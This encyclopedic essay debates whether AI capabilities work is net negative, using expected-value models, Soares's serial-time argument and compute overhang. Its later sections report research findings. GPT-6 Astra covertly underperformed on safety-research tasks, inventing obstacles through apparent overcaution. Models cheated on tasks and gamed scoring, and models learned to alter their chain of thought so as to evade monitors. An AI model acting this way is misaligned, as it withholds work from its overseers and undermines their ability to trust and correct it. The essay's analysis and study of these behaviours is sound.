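# Is work on AI capabilities harmful on balance? Direct and indirect contributions, and reliance on other people's choices

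## What counts as capabilities work, and what it means to call it net negative

Capabilities work is research and engineering whose purpose or main effect is to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to do more. Many people who fear a catastrophe from AI think this work is net negative, meaning that it leaves the world worse off in expectation, because it hastens the arrival of machines that nobody yet knows how to control. Others share the fear but reject the conclusion, and some of them work on capabilities professionally. The debate developed on specialist forums and had become public by 2026. Critics usually direct the argument at engineers who train powerful new systems. It is less clear whether the argument also applies to theorists who build nothing, and how much it matters that a system usually does damage only after somebody else decides to use it.

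Both difficulties came up in a November 2025 exchange on LessWrong, a discussion site that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk. Wei Dai (2025) had argued in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that some safety research may backfire, because solving the problems that company leaders can see leads them to release AI systems sooner. One commenter distrusted arguments that we should not improve something because other people will respond badly, and noted that the standard retort is that "good things are good". Another participant asked whether the case against capabilities work had the same form. The first commenter thought it mostly did not, because capabilities research "directly involves building a dangerous thing", however other people respond.

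The reply was that somebody might make a theoretical advance that is very useful for capabilities work without building anything, and that even someone who builds a more capable system causes harm only if others deploy it before the safety problems are solved or fail to secure it. The same participant added that people who favour capabilities work also rely on the idea that "good things are good". They reason that everyone wants a safe and highly capable AI in the end, so they work on capability and trust others with safety.

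Both observations are correct. What they do to the argument depends on what "capabilities work" covers and what "net negative" compares.

### Terms

*When is AI safety research harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two senses of "capability": how well a system does what its owners want, and what sorts of things it can do at all. A chatbot improves in the first sense when it stops inventing references, and in the second when it learns to design a virus. Fears of catastrophe are mainly about the second.

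Safety research is meant to make AI systems behave as intended or to limit the damage they can do, and alignment research is the part that deals with their aims. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. A superintelligence would far outdo the best humans at nearly all of them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a loss from which humanity's prospects never recover. People who call capabilities work net negative mostly have existential risk in mind. They worry that somebody will build an AGI or a superintelligence before anyone knows how to give it the right aims or correct the wrong ones.

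A frontier AI company trains the most capable systems of its time. After a large revision in August 2024, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as frontier companies, with Mistral and xAI as contenders. Any such list quickly goes out of date, whereas California's law uses a measurable threshold. According to the National Law Review, it defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places the strictest duties on developers with revenues above $500 million a year. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

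### What "net negative" compares

Net negative means worse in expectation than what would have happened without the work, counting benefits as well as harms. "In expectation" refers to expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up. If V stands for how well things turn out, the work is net negative when

E[V | the work happens] < E[V | the work does not happen].

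In an invented example, a project brings medical and commercial benefits worth 10 units, but raises the probability of a catastrophe that would do 10,000 units of harm from 5 percent to 5.2 percent. The added expected harm is 0.002 × 10,000 = 20 units, so the project is net negative by 10. In 998 cases out of 1,000, it makes no difference to whether the catastrophe happens, and people enjoy the benefits. A net negative project can therefore look like a success indefinitely. If a rival would have finished the same project a month later, most of the 10 and most of the 20 would have happened anyway, and only the remainder should be counted.

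This makes "net negative" a different charge from "harmful". Harmful work can still leave the world better than it would have been, and net negative work can have real benefits. Rob Bensinger gives an example of such benefits in *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*, while setting out the views of his colleague Nate Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about AI for two decades. He grants that a working AGI tomorrow would make it easier to run experiments on alignment, but he thinks it would also kill everyone, because the technology would spread before anyone had time to learn from the experiments.

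"Risky" describes the spread of possible outcomes. A test that provokes a dangerous model into misbehaving is risky, but may still lower the total danger if it exposes a fault in time. "Wrong" is a moral verdict, which need not match whether the work is net negative. A researcher who could not have foreseen how a result would be used may have done something net negative without being to blame. Conversely, 80,000 Hours holds that common-sense morality gives a strong reason not to do a harmful job oneself, even if somebody else would do it anyway.

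Whether capabilities work is net negative can also depend on whether the claim is about the whole field, one company, or one person's job. For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered well informed whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances capabilities, and it published the 11 replies without names. One respondent wished the companies would slow down but thought a junior employee's gain in skills probably does more good than their contribution does harm. Another thought that hastening disaster outweighed every side benefit, with narrow exceptions for work done in private. 80,000 Hours chose these people for their range of views, so the answers show how widely informed opinion varies but are little evidence of what most informed people think.

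The claim should also specify when the work is done. Soares and Bensinger call capabilities work done now net negative, because understanding lags behind capabilities, but they do not want AI development to end. Bensinger writes that never building AGI would lose nearly all of the future's value, and that the world should build it as soon as there is good reason to expect a good result.

### Direct and indirect contributions

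People contribute directly to capabilities by building or training a more capable system, and indirectly by helping others do so. The table orders some common cases roughly by how much other people must still do before any harm can follow.

| Contribution | Example | What others must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | A research scientist on a company's next flagship model | Use or release it too early, or fail to secure it |
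| Engineering for it | An engineer who keeps the training computers running | Train the model, then use or release it |
| Selling chips | A maker of processors for AI data centres | Buy the chips and spend them on frontier training |
| Publishing a training method | A paper on training large models with less computing power | Adopt the method in a frontier training run |
| Funding | A hedge fund that invests in AI companies | Spend the money on stronger models |
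| A safety method that improves products | Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers | Turn better products into revenue, and revenue into stronger models |
| Pure theory | A proof about why large networks learn as well as they do | Find a use for it, build a method on it, then adopt the method |

How directly someone works on the finished system is a poor guide to how much they affect capabilities. An engineer's work mostly stays inside one company, while any company can use a published method. Bensinger therefore considers publishing a capabilities advance worse than making it in private, and he thinks researchers shouldn't reveal even that something can be done. One of the people 80,000 Hours consulted also singled out raising money for an AI company and generating excitement about its results as jobs that have unusually large effects on capabilities but teach little that is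 useful for safety.

Another respondent would focus on work that addresses the bottleneck to AGI. Work that makes it cheaper to train large models with a broad understanding of the world probably brings AGI closer, whether through a better network design, a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training), arithmetic with fewer digits, or better hardware. On this view, theory projects and applications to practical problems deserve less scrutiny, even when someone could label them "capabilities". This is sensible advice about the typical project, but it is less useful for guarding against the rare theoretical result that turns out to matter a great deal, which was the case raised in the LessWrong exchange.

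The safety method in the table is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. 80,000 Hours says it made models easier to control and arguably also sped up the whole field. A capabilities gain that is a by-product of work done for another purpose is called a capabilities externality. *Safety and General Capabilities*, from the textbook site AI Safety Book, advises safety researchers to watch for such gains and choose work that advances safety faster than capabilities.

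### Purpose and by-product

In *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* (2023), Soares called pushing the frontier "highly anti-social" and asked people to stop if they were doing it directly and for its own sake. He exempted those who do alignment research and, to their regret, advance capabilities along the way. When a commenter pressed him, he said he was not asking people to avoid every act with some chance of moving the frontier. Plenty of alignment research is entangled with capabilities research, and he thought some people struck the balance badly, but his request was not aimed at them.

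M. Y. Zuo, a commenter, objected that no reader would see themselves as the villain, since everyone would claim the exemption. Soares had already conceded that some people would talk themselves into it. Another commenter gave a better answer: a great many people think faster progress at the frontier is good and pursue it openly, so some people would recognize that the request applies to them. But purpose alone is not enough to define capabilities work, because two people could carry out the same training run and only one of them would be in the forbidden class.

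Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in the discussion under his essay *Defining alignment research*. A commenter had proposed classifying research by its main goal, so that alignment research is work aimed mainly at making AI aligned and capabilities research is work aimed mainly at making it more capable. The commenter argued that people know their own motives better than the distant effects of their work, and usually state those motives. Ngo replied that some of the staff who scale up models at Anthropic probably see a frontier model as a means to study alignment. Under the proposed definition, training one would count as alignment research.

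Classifying research by its effects is also difficult, as Ngo also points out. Good research combines ideas from several fields in ways that become visible only late, and alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good. The definition at the head of this section, "purpose or main effect", is a compromise. Under it, a frontier training run is capabilities work whatever the motive, and so is a failed attempt at a better training method. It does not settle harder cases, such as a safety method that turns out to help sell products.

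A further objection is that most machine-learning research is far from the frontier. Ngo calls it "applications research", meaning work that improves performance in a narrow domain and is unlikely to carry over to others. A hospital system that gets better at finding tumours has gained a capability in the ordinary sense, but nobody in this debate thinks it endangers humanity. The objection works against careless versions of the claim, such as those that count every machine-learning researcher as part of the problem, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim about general capability at the frontier.

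Which work advances the frontier is a matter of judgement, and the answer changes over time. In its 2024 revision, 80,000 Hours thought that training larger models on more data did most to speed up AI progress. It thought that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for particular uses) and building applications did less, though good products attract investment that pays for faster progress. Weeks later OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its skill at reasoning to reinforcement learning applied after the initial training, so anyone who had chosen "post-training" work because they thought it harmless would have had to reconsider.

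### Where the disagreement lies

A rough formula separates the disputes. Let t be the number of days by which a piece of work brings powerful AI forward, v the change in expected value from each day of earlier arrival, and b everything else the work does, such as curing a disease or training a future safety researcher. The work is net negative when

b + t × v < 0.

Whether faster progress is bad is a question about v. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the London AI safety company Conjecture, argues that anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI above 10 percent should find it obvious that speeding up public progress is bad. This argument needs the further premise that people would use the extra time to reduce the danger, because if the danger were 10 percent whenever AGI arrived, an earlier arrival would leave it at 10 percent. AAP's *2026 International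 AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, calling the gap between the pace of AI and the ability to put safeguards in place a "critical challenge", which gives some support to the idea that safeguards need to catch up. On the other side, 80,000 Hours mentions the possibility that delay lets computing power accumulate, making later progress faster and more dangerous.

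The people 80,000 Hours consulted disagreed widely about t, and so about how much one contribution changes. One held that top researchers single-handedly account for large amounts of progress. Another thought that the effect of one more engineer is usually small and that other benefits easily outweigh it. A small t doesn't turn a bad effect into a good one, but it makes it easier for b to outweigh the harm.

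v already includes the effects of other people's choices. If companies and governments could be trusted to hold back every unsafe system, an earlier arrival would do little harm and might be welcome. One respondent expected the reverse, that among several teams the most mistakenly optimistic will release first. In an expected-value calculation, a foreseeable bad decision counts the same as a mechanical fault with equal probability and damage. It may count differently when assigning blame, because someone other than the researcher made the decision and was free to decide otherwise.

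## The argument that faster progress leaves too little time for safety

People who think v is negative, so that every day of earlier arrival makes the future worse, mostly reason from time. Safety research takes years, the arrival of dangerous systems sets its deadline, and capabilities work moves the deadline closer. Worry about the deadline is common inside the companies too. In July 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, senior executives among them, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if that became necessary. Someone could sign it without believing that capabilities work is already net negative. That conclusion takes four premises:

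1. Sufficiently capable AI will cause a catastrophe unless people first solve certain safety problems.
2. Capabilities work brings that AI closer.
3. The same work does not bring the solutions closer by as much.
4. The lost time costs more than the earlier benefits are worth.

Let A be the number of years until the dangerous AI arrives, and R the number of years until researchers have solved the problems. Catastrophe follows if A is smaller than R. Capabilities work reduces A by t years and may also reduce R by s years. Premise 2 is that t is greater than zero, and premise 3 is that s is less than t. Together they imply that capabilities work reduces A − R, so researchers have less time to spare or miss the deadline by more.

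### What each premise needs, and who rejects it

Premise 1 is true only if the default outcome is bad and the mistake is hard to undo. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), argued for the second point in an interview with Reed (2026), *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*. A developer whose experiment produces a weak model notices and tries again, but a serious enough alignment failure may be irreversible.

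Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has long been more hopeful than Irving about the default outcome. Irving recalls that when they discussed this in 2018 or 2019, Amodei expected a model trained on plenty of good behaviour to go on behaving well as it grew. Irving expects a "phase shift" above human level, where there is no data yet. His example is Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that had learned to avoid racist remarks when it answered factual questions. Around 2022 the team also taught it to write poetry, and it readily produced racist poems. Irving grants that stronger models may generalise better. The episode is evidence that good behaviour can fail to carry over to a new domain, but the behaviour of a chatbot from that period doesn't show how often this will happen in a superintelligence.

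Premise 2 is hard to deny for the field as a whole. Critics argue either that it is false for individuals, because somebody else would do the same work, or that a delay now lets computing power accumulate and makes later progress faster.

The companies' safety plans imply that premise 3 is false. Irving describes these plans as training models to have a good character, using capable models to supervise and train their successors, and watching for bad behaviour. If supervision by AI works, safety improves as models improve, and s keeps up with t. Some researchers add that they need capable models to study. Premise 3 can withstand these objections only if some part of safety research cannot be sped up.

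Premise 4 is a comparison of values. The best-known early argument against it comes from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which is also the source of the other side's favourite principle.

### Differential technological development

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development grew out of doubts about bans. *Existential Risks* argues that it is probably impossible to stop everyone from developing a technology with great commercial potential, and that with something like a self-replicating nanomachine, a single breach could be fatal. But governments and funders have some influence over how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps over their order. Bostrom proposed that they slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons, and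 defences against nanomachines before the nanomachines. An advance that helps attack and defence equally counts as neutral, unless a responsible country makes it.

Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He wrote that its dangers are ones "we will have to face at some point no matter what", and that an early superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period between the first nanoweapons and the defences against them. He thought developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. This reasoning works if superintelligence is about equally dangerous whenever it arrives. Anyone who accepts premise 3 thinks a later arrival would be safer, and can use Bostrom's principle to argue for slowing superintelligence down, by treating AI capability as the dangerous technology and alignment as the protective one.

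Twenty years later Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a general proposal for governments and research funders. Their model case is climate change, where developing low-emission energy earlier reduces the damage from fossil fuels. They would delay or halt technologies that increase a risk and favour three kinds that reduce it: safety, defensive and substitute technologies. For AI, alignment would be a safety technology, because it changes the risky system itself. Better computer security would be a defensive technology. A narrow program for designing drugs might substitute for a general system that could also do many other things. In *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, the same group said that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first academic article to set out the principle comprehensively. They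 renamed the principle in the journal version, and Sandbrink (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, presents it under the new name with the same examples.

Sandbrink and his co-authors name two conditions, that someone can foresee what a technology will do and that someone can change when it arrives. They find that both are sometimes possible. Foresight is the harder condition for alignment research, because most of the ways a project might help lie in the future. A researcher can argue that almost any project does more for safety than for capability, and will usually want to believe it.

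People also use the principle to justify projects that advance capabilities if they yield, say, two units of alignment progress for each unit of capability. Nate Soares hears this argument often and thinks most such projects do more harm than good. In 2022 he explained why with a toy model.

### Serial time

Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. 900 of these come in five-year pieces that different people can work on simultaneously, so 180 competent researchers could finish them in five years. Soares thinks it more realistic to picture 1,800 people working for ten years, of whom a tenth do the job correctly half the time, which also comes to 900 person-years. The other 100 person-years form four pieces of 25 years each. The four pieces can be worked on at the same time, but each step within a piece depends on the one before, so the research takes 25 years however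 many people work on it. Calendar time that can't be shortened by adding people is called serial time.

In this model, R is either the 25 years needed for the serial pieces or the time needed for the rest, whichever is longer. Forty competent people who start at once can finish everything in 25 years, with four working on the serial pieces and 36 on the others (36 × 25 = 900 person-years). Adding ten thousand more people would not shorten R, because the serial pieces would still take 25 years.

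Now suppose that AGI is 26 years away, so the forty will finish with a year to spare. Somebody proposes a project that would complete all 900 person-years of parallel work but also bring AGI two years closer. The project would do nine tenths of all alignment research, measured in person-years, but it would cut A from 26 years to 24 and leave R at 25. AGI would then arrive a year before anyone knows how to align it. The tally is wrong because it measures s in person-years and t in years.

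The same trade can be very good when the serial part is shorter. Suppose the four serial pieces take ten years each, and only 20 competent people are available for the parallel work, which would take them 45 years. Without the project, AGI arrives in year 26, when the work is little more than half done. With the project, the time the work needs (R) falls to 10 years and the time until AGI (A) falls to 24, which leaves 14 years to spare. The project also does no harm if AGI is 60 years off, or if AGI is 20 years off and the serial pieces take 25, since in the second case the work would miss the deadline anyway.

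Nobody knows A or R, so the choice depends on probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the serial work has a 50 percent chance of being ready in time, and that losing two years lowers this to 45 percent. Let q be the chance that others would finish the parallel work anyway, and treat the two chances as independent. The probability of success is 0.50 × q without the project and at most 0.45 with it. If q is 60 percent, the project could raise the chance of success from 30 to 45 percent. If q is above 90 percent, the project does harm however much parallel work it completes. Soares says that serial labour is the bottleneck and parallel labour is not, which in effect puts q high.

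Soares draws his evidence from the history of mathematics and science. He doubts that a crowd could have produced general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without somebody withdrawing for years to rethink the basic concepts. He argues that fields often form around slightly wrong ideas, which last until a new generation has both the technical training and the youth to replace them. If alignment needs three such rounds, adding many talented researchers in the last five years will not be enough. He expects that many people can effectively share the work of observing how models behave, but that theoretical work is hard to divide. His historical examples are famous cases chosen because they fit his argument, so they leave open how much of alignment is like them. Soares also acknowledges that his model is simplified.

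Short forecasts also change what the model implies about slowdowns. Irving expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, though he allows that it could take 10 to 20. If it is three years away and safety requires 25 years of serial work, only a delay of more than two decades could help. People who want a slowdown of a few months must believe that the serial work takes much less time than in Soares's example, or that something can shorten it.

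AI might shorten the time that theoretical safety research needs. Irving told Reed that theoretical work may be unusually easy to automate, because models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and check proofs. But Soares's examples are about finding the right concepts, which researchers need before they can state or test a conjecture. Automated research would also speed up capabilities, so whether it helps depends on whether safety or capabilities speeds up more.

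### Whether safety kept pace in 2025 and 2026

AISI roughly measures the speed of capability progress by estimating how long human experts would need for the hardest cybersecurity tasks that AI systems can complete alone. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in November 2025 AISI thought this length was doubling every eight months, which means growth of not quite threefold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate for tasks done with 80 percent reliability to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. Two newer models then beat the faster trend. METR, a nonprofit research group, found a doubling time of about 4.2 months for software engineering. AISI warned that no single benchmark measures capability precisely, and that its results don't show how models would do against defended company networks.

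The pace seems to have picked up again since then. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, said in November 2026 that recent data from METR and Anthropic were consistent with the speed of AI progress roughly doubling over the previous six to twelve months (quoted in Zvi 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

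Safety has no comparable measure, and results from the closest substitute are evidence against premise 3. AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research on more than 30 systems. Testers timed how long it took them to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, an improvement of about 40-fold according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system. These safeguards protect against people misusing a model, but premise 1 is mainly about models whose own aims are wrong, and a model could have such aims even if it were very hard to jailbreak.

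The main protection against misaligned models today is oversight, which means testing systems before use, monitoring them at work and investigating incidents. In May 2026 AISI published a study of oversight based on a literature review, its own analysis and 25 interviews with experts, which is summarised in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* AISI found that current methods largely work on current systems but depend on features that may not last, such as models reasoning in readable text. It identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade, and judged the newer methods too immature to make up for the loss. The experts disagreed about several points, including whether models will move their reasoning into internal states that people cannot read and, if they do, whether monitoring their actions would be enough.

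AISI then tracked these features in the models it tested before release. In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the features were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Two months earlier, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) had reported that progress in capability had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk.

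OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how a model can improve by one measure and get worse by another. The company asked successive models to alter their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. A model that can alter this text on request could also use it to hide what it is doing. On reasoning of moderate length, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent and Astra 60.9 percent, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Yet in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as Sol. This could mean that Astra misbehaves less or that the monitors catch less of its misbehaviour. The drop in warnings is weaker evidence of good behaviour because Astra is also better at controlling what it reveals.

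Better evidence against premise 3 comes from AISI's study of cheating, which gave five models cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules and counted how often they broke them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists rates from 14.1 percent of runs for GPT-5.4 down to 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. The model that cheated least was thus a very capable one, the first to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company and industrial networks. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating and attributed much of the variation to training methods, including alignment training, so safety work evidently has some effect. However, the rates are lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed cases, and the models described their conduct as wrong less than half the time when AISI asked about it.

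Scores on other tests have stayed flat. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it reported results similar to those of GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, along with more signs that the model could tell when it was being tested. Zvi argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that this means safety is falling behind, because tests become more misleading and control becomes harder as models improve. That seems right if stronger models need a higher standard of alignment, as Irving's "phase shift" implies. Flat scores would mean that safety had kept up if a given rate of misbehaviour did the same damage in a strong model as in a weak one.

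An OpenAI study published that month bears on premise 3 more directly, since it compares how much AI helps with the two kinds of research. Staff had noticed that on safety projects Astra invented obstacles, abandoned working solutions and did not say that it was holding back. The researchers then built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, changing only the names, comments and documentation to make one version look like safety research and the other like capabilities research. According to OpenAI's blog, as quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra completed about 10 percent of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16 percent in the capabilities version. Sol had shown no such gap.

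A fuller account on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, suggests that deliberate sabotage is unlikely. The gap shrank to only 0.75 percentage points when the researchers removed every run in which the model had expressed even a brief ethical doubt, so excessive caution is the simplest explanation. This is a fault in one model, and OpenAI may well be able to fix it. Until it does, a laboratory that relies on Astra gets more help with capabilities work than with safety work, which is the imbalance premise 3 describes.

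Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, believes the company is trying its best. But he wrote in September 2026 that it still lacks a plan for aligning a superintelligence and is not clearly on course to have one (reported in Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

On balance, the record of these two years supports premise 3. Particular safeguards improved, some of them a great deal, but as capability accelerated, it became harder to see what models were doing. The record can't show what would have happened at a slower pace, and safety might have lagged just as far behind if the people working on it had used the extra months badly.

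### What people would do with more time

The usual objection to slowing AI progress is that the extra time might not help. It helps only if the time needed for safety work does not grow with it, and the time needed would grow if everyone postponed the hard work until the new deadline came near. Proponents of slowing down respond with lists of things to do in the extra time, but their lists differ.

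Irving says that during a pause of a few months before a dangerous training run, companies could move money and people from capabilities to safety. They could also use safer training methods that are two to ten times slower, which are hard for any company to choose during a race. A longer slowdown would leave time for theory, and his new nonprofit, Resolution, plans to work on subjects from learning theory to philosophy. He doesn't expect a complete proof of safety, but he thinks it would be useful to show that one family of methods fails against a particular obstacle, because companies could then abandon those methods.

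Christiano puts more weight on security and institutions. In Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he calls the existing technical fixes "promising but partial" and says that developers may need to slow down or stop. In his interview he said that security has to come early because, if a company builds a very powerful system and holds it back for safety reasons, somebody may steal it. The company would then have a rival with the same system and less inclination to wait. He also thinks that companies and governments are not yet good enough at assessing risk to notice when things start to go wrong. On this view, a slowdown should first be used to improve security and risk assessment, so that later slowdowns are possible.

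A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* would have progress wait until there was broad agreement that scientists understood the most powerful existing systems, rather than fix the length of the delay in advance. This answers the objection about wasted time, since nobody could get to the next stage just by waiting, but somebody would have to decide when the agreement was broad enough.

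Some people who want more time would not spend it on alignment research. Stephen Casper, a guest on Liron Shapira's podcast, supports a pause in AI development and also wants to halt current alignment research. The case for delay can therefore hold even if alignment research is of doubtful value, provided that other protective work, such as security or regulation, benefits from the time.

There has been a little practical experience with pauses. In 2026 OpenAI found that Astra was extremely good at hacking, and it paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the testers then told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway. OpenAI later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay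 within its instructions or report its work accurately, and it paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards (Eastern Eye, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, citing the Washington Post). GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November with stronger safeguards and monitoring, but with the flat alignment scores described above. A few weeks were evidently enough for security work and testing, but probably too short for the research Irving has in mind and far too short for anything on Soares's scale.

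## Reasons why faster progress could do more good than harm

A few weeks of testing does a company little harm, but a slowdown of several years could do a great deal, and some people who take catastrophe seriously think it would do more harm than good. They argue that safety researchers need capable models, that a pause could end in a sudden jump in capabilities, and that people will die waiting for medicine that AI could have brought them. Someone who cared only about avoiding catastrophe could accept the first two arguments. People who make the third accept that haste is dangerous and weigh the danger against the benefits.

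### Capable models as subjects and as researchers

The 2022 LessWrong post *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn’t discussed more* describes its author's failed attempt to work out how AI might go wrong. Every conclusion had rested on guesses about what an AGI would look like. Deep learning, the method behind today's models, removed some of the guesswork. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, confidently made up answers to questions it knew nothing about, so researchers could study a crude form of deception in a real system. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to fix it. If deep learning had come later and developed faster, researchers would have had less time to learn from it.

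One commenter compared most capabilities research to trying out engine designs. An engineer who finds that a new engine runs surprisingly well has learned very little about why, and would need thermometers and pressure gauges inside it to find out. Someone replied that an engine has to be built before anyone can put gauges in it. Another commenter thought the whole case for faster progress depended on whether more work now would make the later stages more gradual. If it wouldn't, in their view, bringing AGI forward by some number of years would take that many years of work away from every alignment researcher.

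A third commenter asked whether it would be better to have ten years to work on the problem, with the right kind of system to study only in the last two, or six years with that system throughout. If a year of research with the right system is worth k years without it, the longer schedule yields 8 + 2k and the shorter one 6k, so the shorter one is better if k > 2. This calculation treats all years of work as interchangeable, which they are not in Soares's serial-time model. The argument was also stronger before researchers had large language models. If AGI will be a descendant of these models, researchers already have the right kind of system, and a shorter schedule mostly gives them less time.

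Models have since begun to do some of the research themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a 2026 experiment in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one, much as people might one day have to supervise a superintelligence. A score of 0 means the student ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means the student reaches its full ability. Two human researchers spent seven days on methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

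The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain vanished on a production model. Anthropic's technical report adds that the agents gamed the scoring in unanticipated ways, and that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good measures of success. In a follow-up, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public tests for common failures. Models can evidently do useful alignment research when their success can be scored, but no such score exists for the hardest questions about a superintelligence's aims.

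Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, proposed a way round this in February 2026. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* assumes that a company may at some point have to hand safety research, and the strategic decisions that go with it, to AI systems. It argues that the company should use the least capable systems that are good enough, because weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to be secretly working against their developers. But these systems might still lack particular skills, such as conceptual research and good judgement on questions where nobody can check the answer, and companies might not prioritise those skills. The paper proposes to "differentially accelerate" them, so that AI can take over safety work before it reaches more dangerous milestones.

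Redwood Research concedes that some general acceleration may be unavoidable, and would much prefer more time to a hurried handover. It is optimistic because it thinks AI systems that start out trustworthy and wise enough will make their successors more so. It guesses that systems with such a start would have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks if they had a lead of perhaps a month over outside dangers.

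Critics reply that bad judgement and muddled conceptual reasoning also hold AI back when it tries to design better AI. Methods for improving narrow skills also tend to spread. Asking models to think step by step looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers, but it helped inspire later reasoning models. A model also has to be trustworthy before anyone can hand it the work, and making it more skilled doesn't make it trustworthy. Some supporters answer that the companies already spend so much on capabilities that a small safety project could hardly add anything. But this assumes that the companies have already found all the easy improvements, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they have overlooked an easy way to improve conceptual reasoning.

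The forum essay *Anti-Slop Interventions?* argues that if disaster is most likely to come from people relying on "slop", meaning plausible but poor work by AI, then capabilities researchers and alignment researchers want the same improvement. The essay treats this overlap as good news, but the overlap also makes it hard to help one group without helping the other. Nobody has measured whether Redwood's proposal would speed up safety work more than it speeds up dangerous AI. The best faults to correct are those that keep a model from using its existing abilities on safety work. For example, GPT-6 Astra did worse on tasks that looked like safety research, and correcting this need not make the model better at anything else.

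### What happens when a pause ends

Compute overhang is a stock of unused computing power that would allow a sudden jump in capability once development resumed. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, from a research group that studies the course of AI development, explains how a pause could create one:

1. Governments ban all progress in AI capabilities for, say, five years.
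2. Chipmakers go on improving their processors.
3. The ban ends completely, and companies train models with far more computing power than anyone could have used before it.
4. Capability shoots up to roughly where it would have been without the ban.

Safety researchers would then have less time with each new level of capability, and so would everyone else who has to adapt to it.

A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* estimated that after a three-year pause the same money might buy 64 times as much computing power. The commenter assumed three new generations of graphics processors, each four times as good as the last, but based the factor of four on two generations released about two years apart. At that pace, three years would bring a factor of 8.

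Even a complete rebound would not make AGI arrive earlier than it would have without the pause. Suppose that AGI is due in year 10 and that a pause stops all progress from year 3 to year 6. If capability then catches up fully, AGI still arrives in year 10, but researchers have spent three years with old models and have had less time with the newer ones. If progress resumes at its old pace, AGI arrives three years late, and if it makes up half the lost ground, AGI arrives a year and a half late. A pause followed by a partial rebound therefore still gains time, and is harmful only if the time lost with advanced models was worth more than the time gained. The overhang argument thus depends heavily on the claim that safety research needs capable models.

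AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* names two conditions for a fast rebound. First, the restriction must end suddenly or companies must find a way around it. Second, progress must be able to catch up with its old trend, and better chips alone may not be enough for that. Companies learn from each training run how to do the next, so a company that jumped straight to a run ten times larger would probably waste some of it. AI progress also brings in revenue, attracts talented staff and produces tools that speed up research, and a pause would interrupt all of these.

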